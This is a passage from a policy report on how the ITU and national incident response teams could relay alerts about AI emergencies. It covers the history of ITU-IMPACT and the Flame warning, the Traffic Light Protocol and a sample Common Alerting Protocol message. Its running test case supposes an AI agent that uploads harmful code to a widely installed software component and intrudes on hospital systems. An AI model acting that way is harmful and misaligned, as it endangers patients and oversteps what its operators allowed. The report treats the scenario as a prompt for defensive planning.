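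Governments would almost certainly demand a similar exemption from an AI reporting system, since no major power will agree to report its own cyber operations. Copying Article 48 would leave a larger gap for AI than it does for radio, because an army and a bank may use the same commercial model, whereas a military radar is usually a separate machine from a phone mast. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could say the agent was doing defence work, and outsiders could not check.

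A narrower exemption might be acceptable if it covered what a military system is for and how it works, but not its effects on civilians in other countries. A defence ministry could then warn that a component is dangerous and explain how to remove it, without saying who wrote it or why. Israel's 15-minute limit shows that a military can accept restrictions on side effects and keep the capability. A draft recommendation presented in slides from techUK, a British trade association, takes a similar approach to governments' own jamming. It would have those who jam or spoof navigation signals coordinate with aviation and maritime authorities, and it includes sample warning notices for ships and aircraft.

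The exemption also affects who should be on the contact list. Russia told Lithuania that a separate authority decides the signals' strength and duration, so the officials who received the complaints could not turn them off. A civilian AI ministry would have the same difficulty if the agent belonged to its country's armed forces. Each country would also need to name a contact in its defence ministry who has the power to stop an operation, even at a weekend.

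## What happened to the ITU-IMPACT global cyber threat centre?

The interference procedure passes complaints from one government to another, but the ITU has also tried something closer to a central alert service, through the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), a public-private organisation in Malaysia. From 2009, IMPACT offered ITU members early warnings of cyberattacks, analysis of harmful software and help in a crisis. Well over a hundred countries signed up, but only one of its warnings seems to have attracted much attention, and the work stopped in 2016.

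### Where IMPACT came from

The World Summit on the Information Society put the ITU in charge of following up its goal of confidence and security in the use of ICTs. In May 2007 Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's Secretary-General, responded with the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, a framework for cooperation on laws, technical measures, institutions and training. According to Maurer's (2011) study of cybersecurity at the UN, an expert group then met three times and recommended, among other things, model laws and an index of countries' readiness. Neither the framework nor these recommendations provided a way to warn anyone of an attack.

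Malaysia offered the missing facilities, which ITU (2008) valued at $13 million. Under a memorandum signed in 2008, IMPACT's headquarters became the Agenda's physical home. The building opened on 20 March 2009 in Cyberjaya, a technology town outside Kuala Lumpur, according to ITU Journal's *ITU's Global Cybersecurity Agenda housed in new centre in Malaysia* (2009). The same month, IMPACT changed "Cyber-Terrorism" in its name to "Cyber Threats".

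IMPACT was separate from the ITU. Its chairman was Mohd Noor Amin, and its advisory board included the chairman of Symantec, an American security company. The working centre was in Malaysia, while the ITU had a "virtual showcase" of the early warning system in Geneva. In SC Cyberworld's promotional piece *Cyberjaya-based IMPACT to provide cybersecurity support to 136 countries* (2011), Amin said the partnership made Cyberjaya "the world's cybersecurity hub" and would bring Malaysia jobs and investment.

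Governments joined at the ITU's invitation. The letter in ITU's *Deployment of Cybersecurity Capabilities* informed them of the new centre, and a later ITU brochure promised access "at no cost" and help setting up a national response team. Dark Reading's *National Cybersecurity Agencies Most Effective Against Cyber Attacks* gave an early count of 37 partner countries using some or all of the services. Membership had reached 136 countries by September 2011 and 145 by June 2013. Joining was free and seems to have involved few duties, so the later totals mostly show that governments were willing to accept a free offer. The figure of 37 is more informative because it counts countries that were using the services.

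### Inside the Global Response Centre

The Global Response Centre was the operational part of IMPACT, alongside centres for training, research and policy. ITU's *Curbing Cyberthreats* describes the two main tools the centre gave members. The first, the Network Early Warning System (NEWS), combined threat data from security companies and other sources into a single feed. Members could see a global severity level with suggested remedies, and charts and maps of recent attacks. They could also upload a suspicious file and receive a technical analysis, which would have been valuable to a government with no malware analysts on staff.

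The second tool was a closed platform called ESCAPE, short for Electronically Secure Collaboration Application Platform for Experts. It held a database of specialists, government officials and response teams. A country under attack could bring together people in it from several countries and work with them online. ITU said this would let the centre act as a "one-stop" coordination point in emergencies.

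In the ITU's descriptions, the centre covered four of the five tasks of an alert function. Members could send it a sample, its analysts could assess the sample, NEWS could circulate the findings, and ESCAPE could coordinate the response. The missing task was deciding whether to issue a warning. The descriptions seem to include neither a threshold for issuing an alert nor a named official with the authority to issue one.

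There is also little evidence of how the tools performed. IMPACT showed the early warning system at the ITU's 2009 trade fair, and Developing Telecoms' *Malaysian centre heads up ITU/IMPACT global cybercrime defence* (2009) called the system one of the most advanced in the world. But nobody seems to have published a log of its alerts, with times and recipients, or a count of the files members uploaded.

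The best record of the partnership's results is ITU (2013)'s summary of the Council's session. According to the summary, the partnership assessed 41 countries' readiness for a national response team, completed teams in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Montenegro and Zambia, and ran drills for 18 countries. This is useful development work, but the summary doesn't mention any alerts, and the ITU would probably have included a successful one. The ITU's regular reporting was slower than an alert. It passed on threat reports from Symantec, and according to Maurer, Touré sent the UN Secretary-General a threat assessment every quarter.

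### The Flame warning

The best-remembered alert concerned Flame, a spying program that could copy files, take screenshots and record conversations. In GBH's *Flame Virus Fuels Political Heat Over Cyber Threats* (2012), Marco Obiso, the ITU's cybersecurity coordinator, explained that the ITU had noticed something wiping information from computers in the Middle East and asked Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, to investigate. The company found Flame while looking for the wiper, which was still missing at the time of the report. Kaspersky Lab said Flame had been spreading since March 2010 without any security software detecting it.

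Security companies then moved faster than the ITU. Sophos' *W32/Flame-A* (2012) shows that the British company had protection available by 19:06 GMT on Monday 28 May 2012. In a release dated the next day, Kaspersky Lab (2012) announced the discovery and said that the ITU would alert governments through the IMPACT network, which then had 142 countries. That same Tuesday, Obiso told Reuters about a confidential warning to Member States, calling it "the most serious (cyber) warning we have ever put out". However, the Reuters story, carried by Stabroek News as *UN agency plans major warning on Flame virus risk* (2012), describes the warning as still to come. Iran's response team had already issued an alert, according to Prince's *U.N. Warns Member Countries of 'Flame' Cyber-Spying Malware* (2012). On 31 May, the ITU (2012) publicly called for global cooperation against such threats and promoted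 its next trade fair as a place to discuss them.

The ITU doesn't seem to have published when the confidential warning went out or how many governments opened it. By then, any security team that followed the news knew about Flame and needed instructions. ICS-CERT and US-CERT (2012), two US government response teams, issued a public advisory telling organisations to update their antivirus software, keep industrial control systems off the open internet and put them behind firewalls. The ITU's warning may have included similar steps, but Obiso publicly advised only that countries "should be on alert".

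The ITU's main contribution was probably requesting the investigation that found Flame. Without that request, Flame might have gone unnoticed for longer. Kaspersky Lab credited the ITU for this, although being linked with a UN agency was also good publicity for the company.

Some American observers suspected a political motive. GBH reported that they pointed out the ITU had never issued an alert like this one or drawn attention to threats from Russia or China. Flame seemed to target Iran, so suspicion fell on the United States and Israel. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's head, had put his name to the alert, and GBH described him as close to the Russian government. Jeffrey Carr, a cybersecurity researcher, called the company's analysis "overblown" and thought this made a political motive more likely. Obiso replied that the ITU was "not interested in geopolitics" and that Kaspersky's nationality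 was irrelevant.

The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial. Flame was real, and the US government's own teams thought it worth an advisory. But Carr had a point about proportion. The Jerusalem Post's *International Telecommunications Union to issue warning to member nations* quotes Obiso calling Flame "a much more serious threat than Stuxnet", the program that had attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Sophos recorded only a few reports, and on 1 June HKCERT (2012), Hong Kong's response team, rated the impact on the general public there as low. Both assessments may be right, since a spying program can do great damage to a few targets. A single global severity level is therefore of limited use to a team in Hong Kong.

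Obiso also told Reuters that a nation state was probably behind Flame. The inference was reasonable, but it didn't help anyone remove the program, and it made a technical warning look like an accusation against an ITU member.

### How the partnership ended

The ITU's public account is a disclaimer at the bottom of *Global Collaboration*, a web page about its cybersecurity partners. All activities with IMPACT ended in 2016, after the two organisations completed their remaining projects. At the beginning of 2018, IMPACT announced its formal dissolution, which immediately terminated its agreements with the ITU. The ITU gives no reason for either event.

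If only leftover projects remained in 2016, the partners had presumably stopped starting new ones earlier. The Global Cybersecurity Agenda outlasted the centre that housed it. *ITU and Cybersescurity* (Palacios, 2025), a set of slides by an ITU programme officer, still presents the agenda as part of the ITU's mandate.

### Why it may have ended

Every explanation for the closure is therefore an inference, though some are better supported. The most convincing is that IMPACT duplicated networks that already worked. National response teams had long exchanged warnings through FIRST, the association of incident response teams that is now an ITU member. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that such teams often gain international recognition by taking part in FIRST or a regional network. In June 2013, Council members asked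 how IMPACT related to FIRST, which suggests that the division of work wasn't obvious even to the people overseeing it.

During the Flame episode, a well-equipped country could get the news from the press, a fix from its antivirus supplier and advice from its own team. IMPACT had the most to offer countries without a team. But it was also helping those countries build teams, which would reduce their need for its alerts.

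IMPACT's reliance on security companies made this problem worse. The companies that supplied the threat data also had paying customers to protect, and could reach them directly. There is no sign that any supplier withdrew its data, but IMPACT probably could not have been consistently faster than the companies themselves.

Dependence on Malaysia is also a plausible cause. In January 2016 Malaysia's cabinet decided to create a national cyber security agency, according to The Sun's *Zahid*. The government might well have lost interest in IMPACT once it was paying for its own agency, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The partnership had also lost its main sponsor inside the ITU when Touré, who according to Maurer counted cybercrime among his top three priorities, left office at the end of 2014.

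Doubts about the ITU's competence and mandate are well documented, but their effect on IMPACT is not. CircleID's *A Short History of ITU Network Security Activity* (2012), by a former leader of the ITU's cybersecurity standards work, argues that the ITU lacked the competence to handle network security and that the real work happened elsewhere. The article was written to oppose a new treaty role for the ITU and doesn't mention IMPACT.

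Some governments also wanted more control over the ITU's partnerships. The 2013 Council received the memorandum with IMPACT as an information document, five years after the two sides signed it and four days after members debated the partnership. The United States (2013) had submitted a paper on memoranda of understanding to the same session. The next year, the Plenipotentiary Conference told the Council to set up a review of agreements with financial or strategic implications. The United States' *ITU Participation in MoUs with Financial and/or Strategic Implications* (2017) argued that the Council should receive such agreements as input documents rather than information documents, so that it could give guidance. This objection closely fits how the ITU handled the IMPACT memorandum, but the paper doesn't name IMPACT.

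It is harder to tell whether the leading cyber powers stayed out. In June 2013, 48 of the ITU's 193 Member States had not joined, and the published totals don't show which ones. The assistance went largely to developing countries and eastern Europe. If the strongest national teams were missing, the early warning feed would have lacked some of the best reports, which would have mattered more to its quality than the number of members.

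The countries that received help seem to have liked it. Many Council members praised the partnership in 2013, and that October participating governments met in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, and adopted a declaration, which ITU (2013) sent to all its members. But these countries weren't paying for IMPACT, so their support couldn't keep it open.

### What a successor for AI would have to do differently

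An AI alert desk should have several funders, each bound to give perhaps a year's notice before leaving, and a second site that could take over. IMPACT's dissolution immediately ended its agreements with the ITU. This did little harm because the work had already stopped, but a live alert service could not close so suddenly. The Council should also see the founding agreement before anyone signs it. The American draft of 2017 allowed an exception for urgent cases, provided the Council could later require changes or end the agreement.

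The desk would need more than one source of technical judgement. Other companies could check Kaspersky Lab's work because there were copies of Flame on infected computers. For an AI agent, the host would have to agree in advance on access to the developer's records and get a second opinion from somebody who doesn't compete with the developer. If the ITU issued a global warning about an American model on the word of a Chinese laboratory, the reaction would probably be at least as hostile as it was over Flame.

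The warning should begin with what to do. Who built an agent matters if the developer has to shut it down, but speculation about which government might be behind it can wait. ITU officials also shouldn't describe a confidential warning to Reuters before the recipients have it.

It would make sense for a new desk in Geneva to start with the incidents that existing networks handle worst. FIRST and the national teams would probably circulate a warning about harmful code faster than the new desk could, but they have much less experience with stolen model weights or a developer losing control of a system. In those cases, the first warning may contain no code to block.

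Finally, the desk should record when each report arrived, when the warning went out and how many countries opened it, and publish those figures once the emergency is over. IMPACT could report that 145 countries had access to its centre, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone in Kenya, for example, would read a warning sent on a Saturday.

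## Could national computer incident response teams relay AI alerts?

After IMPACT closed, the ITU kept helping countries set up national computer incident response teams. An AI alert service could use those teams to reach hospitals and companies that would never be on its own list. The teams suit the test case well because they routinely remove harmful code from computers. They would be much less useful if a laboratory found that its model could help someone design a pathogen.

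### What a national team does

According to ITU's *Resolution 58* (2024), a national computer incident response team (CIRT) can give other countries a single point of contact and help coordinate its own country's sector-specific teams. The resolution uses "CIRT" for a broad set of institutions, including cyber security centres and security operation centres, so an alert desk would have to find out which institution fills this role in each country.

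When a warning arrives, the team checks it, works out which organisations in the country run the affected software, and advises them on what to do. It usually can't force them to act, so a private hospital, for example, can often refuse to switch off its booking system.

ITU (2021) divides building a team into four phases: assessment, design, establishment and enhancement. Cybil Portal's *PSE National CIRT Assessment* describes the assessment the ITU planned for Palestine in 2014. The assessors would study the state of cybersecurity there and the institutional arrangements a team would need, talk to the people involved, give some basic training and write a report. Design covers equipment, among other things. Establishment puts the team into operation, and enhancement improves it later.

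Countries don't always follow that order. Guyana's cabinet approved a team in January 2013, but the ITU didn't finish its readiness assessment until March 2021, according to Cybil Portal's *CIRT Readiness Assessment Guyana*. The ITU then helped train the team, which had existed for years.

Keeping a team running may be harder than setting one up. A team needs money, staff, technology, working relations with companies, and a legal basis, and the ITU acknowledges that developing countries are short of several of these. An alert service would also require night and weekend shifts.

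### How many countries have one

The ITU has assessed 85 countries but built national response teams in far fewer. Its undated programme page, *National CIRT*, lists teams the ITU has established in 15 countries, including Ghana, Jamaica and Zambia, and four more in progress. The page also gives a total of 17 countries where the ITU has "established or enhanced" a team, but the two enhanced teams, in Kenya and Barbados, are also listed as established. Some of the other assessed countries presumably built a team themselves or with another donor's help.

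A fair guess is that between 50 and 60 countries still have no team. The ITU's report to its Council counted 132 countries with one in 2024, which would leave 62 Member States without. The programme page counts 143 national teams, which would leave 51. Neither subtraction is exact, because Cyprus has two teams and the ITU's lists include places that are not Member States, such as Bermuda.

Those figures count teams without testing whether they respond. The ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, whose fifth edition came out in September 2024, compares countries' laws, technical measures, institutions, training and cooperation. It relies largely on governments' answers to a questionnaire, so it can show that a country has a team but not that anyone there answers the phone at night. The index sorts countries into tiers, and in 2025 the members told the ITU to keep doing so rather than rank them individually.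 Tiers spare governments some embarrassment but give little help in deciding which contacts to test first.

CyberDrills, the ITU's exercises for response teams, are better evidence of readiness. By 2026 the ITU had run more than 60, four of them global, with over 160 countries taking part. Ten took place in 2024 and drew more than 1,500 professionals from 146 countries, according to ITU's *Year in review 2024*. More countries have joined a drill than have a response team, so some must have sent people from a ministry or regulator. Through the drills, ITU staff have met many of the people who would receive an AI alert. However, participants know the date in advance, and an unannounced drill on a Saturday would be a better test of readiness.

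### From the developer to the hospital

In the test case, the developer in California would first call the US national team, which is part of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Companies can already share information about AI-related cyber incidents with CISA, which published a playbook for doing so in January 2025, though sharing is voluntary. The developer's lawyers might think first of SB 53, which directs reports of critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but that office has no particular reason to know whom to call in Nairobi.

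CISA would then pass the report to a central desk, but no such desk exists now. The ITU has had nothing like it since IMPACT's Global Response Centre. The developer should also be free to write to the desk directly when it calls CISA, because otherwise a slow or reluctant home government could delay the alert to other countries.

The desk would send the alert to the other national teams. The ITU helps build such teams and knows many of them, but it doesn't run their daily exchange of warnings. To send them alerts, it would need a tested night-time contact for each team. It would also need to exchange cryptographic keys with them beforehand, so that a team in Montenegro, for example, could tell a real alert from a forged one. Otherwise, an attacker could spread harmful code by forging an alert that told hospitals to install a "fix".

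The last link, from each national team to the operators of affected systems, varies most in quality. In the EU, hospitals and other essential organisations must give their national team or another authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Teams there should therefore already know the hospitals, and may hear of the harmful code from a victim before the developer tells them. A new team with six staff may not have a list of hospitals.

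A country without a response team needs another contact to receive alerts, and the ITU could find one in its directory of ministers and regulators. The directory is a poor way to reach technical staff, and a telecommunications regulator can't clean a hospital's computers, but the regulator could ask network operators to block the addresses that the code contacts for instructions.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

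Response teams label messages to tell recipients how widely they may share them. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, maintains the labeling standard, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which currently has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | A flaw the agent exploited that nobody has yet fixed |
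| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Records that a national team needs to check the report |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | The component's name and how to remove it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public | Signs of infection for other security teams to look for |
| Clear | Anyone | A public warning that names the component |

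For a national team, "clients" includes the organisations it serves, so it can pass an Amber message on to hospitals, but it must keep an Amber+Strict message within the team. A developer who chose the stricter label out of caution could therefore prevent hospitals from getting the instructions, even if every team followed the rules. The desk should ask for a short message with the removal steps, which national teams can pass on, and a separate, longer one with the sensitive details for a few specialists.

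The protocol depends on trust. A team that leaks a Red message commits no offence under the protocol, though it may receive fewer afterwards. The labels also restrict who can see a message but not how recipients use it. Britain's national team is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into computers, and several other governments have similar arrangements. A description of an unfixed flaw should therefore not go to every national team, and most wouldn't need it to remove the component.

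### The networks that teams already use

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) dates from 1990 and has several hundred member teams from governments, companies and universities. New members need existing members to sponsor them, so the recipient of a warning often knows the sender or knows somebody who does. This familiarity is probably why teams act quickly on each other's messages, and a UN agency can't create it by resolution.

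However, many poorer countries have no team in FIRST, and in March 2022 it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine. Harmful code would spread to Russian hospitals too, and from there to other countries. An ITU desk would have every government on its list, including those that a private association has excluded.

The EU's network links the teams of its member states and the team that protects the EU's own institutions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the network's secretariat. Cooperation is based on EU law, which makes it more dependable than a voluntary arrangement. But the network covers only 27 of the dozens of countries where the harmful code might be running.

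The UN's directory of government contact points is the most direct alternative to an ITU list. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) recounts that UN expert groups proposed the directory in reports of 2013 and 2015. Governments agreed in 2022 to set it up, and it opened in May 2024. More than 120 countries have since joined, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*. It took about a decade to get from the proposal to a working list of names, which is a discouraging precedent for setting up a global AI alert list by next year.

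The directory is one of eight measures meant to build confidence between governments, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. Each country can name a diplomat and a technical official. If a power station fails and the government suspects a neighbour, each side has someone to call before the dispute gets worse. These contacts would also help in the first hours of an AI emergency, when a state attack may be hard to rule out. But the directory doesn't provide a way to assess reports or decide when to warn everyone.

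The ITU should copy the directory's "ping" test, which its manager sends to check that contact details are current. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reported that most countries took part in the first one. The UN also planned a simulation exercise for early 2025. Russia now wants to improve the directory and has proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association. Those exercises could overlap heavily with CyberDrills.

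Small countries have the best reason to object to another channel. According to a United Nations transcript, Vanuatu supported the directory in July 2026 but told fellow members that administrations like its own run all of these channels at once, "often through the same handful of officials". It wanted clear guidance on what each channel is for, and argued that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

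The ITU would do better to fill the gaps in these three networks than to build a fourth. The officials in Vanuatu would then get one message instead of four. The ITU could send alerts through FIRST and the EU's network where they work, ask the UN to let it use the directory, and keep its own contacts for countries that none of the three reaches.

### New duties for AI incidents

The ITU's members have already told it to work in roughly this way. Resolution 69, adopted by its development conference, covers CIRTs and instructs ITU staff to avoid duplicating other organisations' efforts and to encourage developing countries to take part in bodies such as FIRST. Members revised the resolution in Baku in 2025, describing preparedness in developing countries as "improved, but still low".

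The revised text mentions AI in two places. It cites Resolution 214 as setting the scope of the ITU's support for national teams on AI, and it invites companies and universities to contribute to studies of the difficulties teams face as AI develops. It also encourages governments to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but only voluntarily. None of this requires a CIRT to accept a report about an AI system. The ITU may help to create teams only "within existing budgetary resources", which are unlikely to cover round-the-clock staffing.

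Resolution 45, on cybersecurity cooperation, also gained a reference to Resolution 214. All six of the ITU's regional groups had proposed changes to Resolution 45, according to the Internet Society's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Summary Issues Matrix* (2025). The revised resolution is mostly about training, awareness and skills. It names cybersecurity as one of the ITU's priorities, but only within the ITU's "area of core competence", much the same limit that governments put on its AI work.

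The word "response" in ITU's *Resolution 130* (2022), the Plenipotentiary Conference's main text on cybersecurity, is a better basis for an alert desk than anything in Resolution 214. As Resolution 69 quotes it, protecting networks takes coordinated action on "prevention, preparation, response and recovery", and the ITU has "a lead role to play" within its mandate. The 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26) may have changed the wording.

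Reporting rules differ. Since 2022, India has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to its national team within six hours. This requirement does not clearly cover attacks carried out by an AI model. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents with the most powerful models go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Unless the AI Office contacts the CIRTs immediately, the people who can remove the code may hear about it late.

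The UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity discussed AI at its first substantive meeting in July 2026. Delegates said that AI speeds up attacks and helps less skilled attackers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. They also asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's other discussions of AI's impact and governance. Australia and Egypt lead the forum's group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure. After the Medicare breach, Australia would be a natural choice to raise the question of what national teams should do when the intruder is a company's own AI agent.

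### Which emergencies suit a CIRT

Incident response teams are best suited to alerts about intrusions by AI agents. The victims' computers hold evidence, the teams can look for the same signs on other systems, and the remedy is usually to remove or block something or install an update. At first, it matters little whether a person or a model wrote the code. The main difference is speed. An agent may change its methods while the teams are still reading the first alert, so the desk would have to keep sending corrections.

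National computer incident response teams could handle only part of an alert about stolen model weights. They could warn other developers how the thieves got in and ask hosting companies to look for the stolen copy. But they couldn't say what the thieves might do with the model, and most of the world's hospitals would have nothing to fix.

National response teams are poorly suited to relaying alerts about a dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing. There may be no victim, no infected machine and no address to block. The people who need to know are the officials who can assess the model and, if necessary, ask the developer to delay its release. Alerting about 140 response teams might do harm, because it would tell many more people which model to ask for dangerous help.

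Health authorities already have a better route than CIRTs for alerts about biological risks. The International Health Regulations require each participating country to have a national focal point that the WHO can reach at all times. A report that somebody has used a model to design a pathogen should go to that focal point and to the security services, with a copy to the CIRT only if there are accounts or servers to trace. A national AI safety institute is the obvious recipient for an alert about a capability found in testing, but few countries have one.

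## Could AI alerts use the Common Alerting Protocol?

Response teams, health ministries and AI safety institutes could act faster on AI alerts if every alert had the same layout and their software could sort them. The ITU already publishes a suitable standard, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which weather services and disaster agencies use for storms, floods and earthquakes. AI alerts fit it surprisingly well. The main difficulties are keeping details secret and proving who sent the message, and both are fairly easy to solve.

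### Where CAP came from

In November 2000 the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, recommended a standard way to collect and relay warnings of every kind. According to *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (OASIS, 2010), an international group of more than 130 emergency managers and technical experts took up the recommendation in 2001 and tested drafts of the protocol in Virginia and California over the next two years. OASIS, a non-profit that publishes open data standards, adopted version 1.0 in 2004, 1.1 in 2005 and 1.2 in 2010.

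The ITU adopted CAP from OASIS as Recommendation X.1303, which corresponds to version 1.1. A second edition, X.1303 bis, is technically equivalent to version 1.2, according to ITU-T's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014). Training slides from ITU (2025) date the first adoption to 2006, but 2007 is more likely, because Paul (2007), in *Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)*, told an ITU mailing list that November that X.1303 was now on the ITU's website in pre-published form.

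The ITU therefore took about two years to adopt version 1.1 and nearly four to adopt version 1.2. Anyone who wanted a new AI field in the standard itself would have to persuade OASIS first and then wait for the ITU. CAP makes an alert system easier to build, but it is only a weak reason to put that system in the ITU, because CAP is free for anyone to use and another host could send AI alerts in the same format.

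### How a message works

A CAP message has up to four kinds of block. The alert block works like an envelope, with six mandatory fields: an identifier, the sender, the time, the status, the message type and the scope (who may see it). The status field separates real alerts from exercises, technical tests and drafts.

The info block describes the event. Its five mandatory fields are a category, the type of event, and ratings for urgency, severity and certainty. A message can contain several info blocks, for example one in each language. The other two blocks are optional. A resource block carries a file such as a map or photograph, and an area block describes the place affected.

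The headline, description and instruction are optional too. A message can therefore be valid under the standard without telling anyone what to do.

The three ratings use fixed scales, each of which also allows "Unknown".

| Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: act now | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: it has happened or is happening |
| Expected: act within the next hour | Severe: significant threat | Likely: above about 50 per cent |
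| Future: act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat | Possible: about 50 per cent or less |
| Past: no need to act any more | Minor: minimal or no known threat | Unlikely: close to zero |

Separate scales for severity and likelihood let a forecaster warn of an unlikely catastrophe without exaggerating the odds. IMPACT's early warning system had a single global severity level, so it couldn't do that.

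To correct an alert, the sender issues an "Update", which replaces the earlier message and refers to it by its sender, identifier and time. A "Cancel" message withdraws the earlier one. In an OASIS example, when a false alarm is cancelled, telephone systems stop dialling people, broadcasters announce the cancellation, and highway signs return to normal.

Recipients can answer with an "Ack", which confirms that they have received and accepted a message, or an "Error", which rejects it. An AI alert desk could use the Acks to count how many countries had received its warning. But software can send an Ack before anyone has read the warning, so the desk should also ask for a reply from a person.

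### How a receiver knows who sent it

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the ITU developed a Register of Alerting Authorities, which lists the institutions that each country trusts to issue warnings. Each institution has a unique designator that it puts in its messages. Services that collect and republish alerts, including Google's, use the register to check that a source is official.

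However, anyone can copy a designator. A digital signature is stronger proof, because it is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches the message if somebody alters the text. CAP permits signatures but doesn't require them. Software that can't check a signature must still process the message, but it should tell the user that it couldn't check the signature.

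That rule makes sense for tornado warnings, because people may die if they miss a real one but lose only an hour if they take shelter after a forged one. The rule is much riskier for an alert that tells hospitals to delete or replace software.

The register is also closely tied to weather agencies. In an August 2026 letter, WMO (2026) asked each country's permanent representative to nominate the editors who maintain the country's entries and to name its official providers of warnings about weather, water, climate and environmental hazards. A national cyber team that wanted an entry might have to ask its country's weather service. ITU defines alerting authorities as government agencies, so an ITU desk that issued alerts in its own name would be an odd addition to the register.

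The register is also too slow to carry an emergency alert by itself. The ITU warns in its slides that the register supports aggregation and public awareness, "not real-time dissemination", because the services that rely on it check for new messages only periodically. An AI desk should send its alerts straight to the national teams.

### How widely countries use CAP

In 2021 the WMO, the ITU and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation called for every country to be able to send CAP alerts by 2025 (Norman, 2021, *WMO joins international organizations to issue call to action*). In a letter of August 2026, the WMO was still asking members to use CAP routinely "where feasible", so evidently not every country had met the goal.

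No current count of the countries that send CAP alerts seems to be public. By 2024, the register had at least one record for each of the WMO's 193 members, according to WMO (2024), but a record doesn't show that the institution uses CAP. The number of countries with an early warning system covering several hazards is a better guide to readiness. It had more than doubled to 119 by November 2025, according to Climate Centre's *WMO* (2025), though only 43 per cent of small island states had such a system. In countries without one, recipients might not have software that opens a CAP file, so the desk should also send the same text in an ordinary email.

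The ITU's main work on spreading warnings is in Early Warnings for All, where it leads on delivering them. Its Early Warning Connectivity Map uses AI to show where people live beyond the reach of mobile alerts. By March 2026 the ITU had results for 33 countries and was training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use the tool. The ITU also coordinates the programme's AI sub-group, but that group works on using AI to warn of natural hazards. The map would help a government warn its public about an AI emergency, but it would not help the desk find out whether it could reach particular staff, such as a hospital's IT manager, by email at the weekend.

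### A message for the Friday-evening case

In the test case, the desk might send its first alert at 6.10 a.m. on Saturday in Geneva (9.10 p.m. on Friday in California). The component's name, the addresses and the details below are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AI-2027-0003 |
| Sender | ai-desk.example |
| Sent | 2027-01-16T06:10:00+01:00 |
| Status | Actual |
| Message type | Alert |
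| Scope | Restricted |
| Restriction | TLP Amber: national teams may pass this to the organisations they serve |
| Incident | examplelib-january |
| Language | English |
| Category | Infra; Security |
| Event | Harmful code in a public software component |
| Response type | Avoid; Assess |
| Urgency | Immediate |
| Severity | Severe |
| Certainty | Observed |
| Expires | 2027-01-16T12:10:00+01:00 |
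| Headline | Remove examplelib 4.1.2 now. It contains harmful code. |
| Description | An AI agent uploaded this version on 15 January. Computers in at least 30 countries have installed it. The effect on hospital networks is unknown. |
| Instruction | Search for version 4.1.2. Disconnect affected computers, delete the component and restore version 4.1.1. Do not install a "fix" from any other source. |
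| Contact | The duty officer's telephone number |
| Parameters | Digital fingerprint of the harmful file; name of the developer; AI involvement confirmed by the developer |
| Resource | File listing signs of infection |
| Area description | Worldwide |

A technician in Nairobi could act on this message because it names the component and explains how to remove it. The headline is well under the 160-character limit that OASIS suggests. The attached file could be in STIX, a format that response teams already use to exchange signs of infection, so CAP wouldn't have to replace their usual tools.

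CAP has no category for AI or cyberattacks. "Infra" covers utilities and telecommunications, while "Security" covers police, military and private security. CAP does have a category for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, which would suit an alert about a model that helps somebody design a pathogen. The lack of an AI category is a minor problem, because a message can have several categories and the event field accepts any text. A standard event name would help software sort the alerts, and OASIS's *Event Terms List*, a guide to names for CAP events, is an obvious place to propose one.

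The area block is harder to use well. It is optional, and "Worldwide" is a valid description, but software that sorts alerts by place works best with a shape on a map. A circle around Geneva with a radius of about 20,000 kilometres would cover the whole planet, so it wouldn't help recipients work out whether they were affected. A list of affected countries would be more informative, but it would be out of date within the hour and some governments would object to being on it. A hospital's risk depends on the software it has installed. The desk can put the version number in a parameter, but ordinary CAP software wouldn't filter by it.

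Expiry times also suit storms better than code, because examplelib 4.1.2 stays on a computer until somebody deletes it. If the desk let the alert expire at lunchtime, some recipients might reasonably assume that the danger was over. To avoid this, the desk would have to send an update before each deadline, even if it had nothing new to report.

### Rating a failure nobody has seen before

Certainty is the hardest field to fill in. "Observed" is correct for the spread of the code, but hospital staff mainly need to know whether the code will shut down their computers. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of similar storms. Nobody has a comparable record for a new kind of AI failure, so a duty officer who chose "Likely" would be guessing that the chance was above 50 per cent. "Unknown" would be accurate, but a busy recipient might give such an alert low priority.

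CAP allows separate info blocks for different levels of probability. The desk could rate the spread as observed and severe, and a hospital shutdown as possible and extreme. But CAP doesn't let a later block override an earlier one in the same language for the same target area, and two certainty ratings for the same hospitals seem to conflict with that rule. It would be simpler to rate only the event that has happened and describe the feared consequence in words.

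The certainty scale also has no way to express doubt about whether AI was involved. That doubt matters little to the person deleting the component but more to a national team planning its weekend work, because an agent that is still running may change its methods. The sample message uses a parameter to show how certain AI involvement is, with "confirmed by the developer" as one of perhaps four standard answers.

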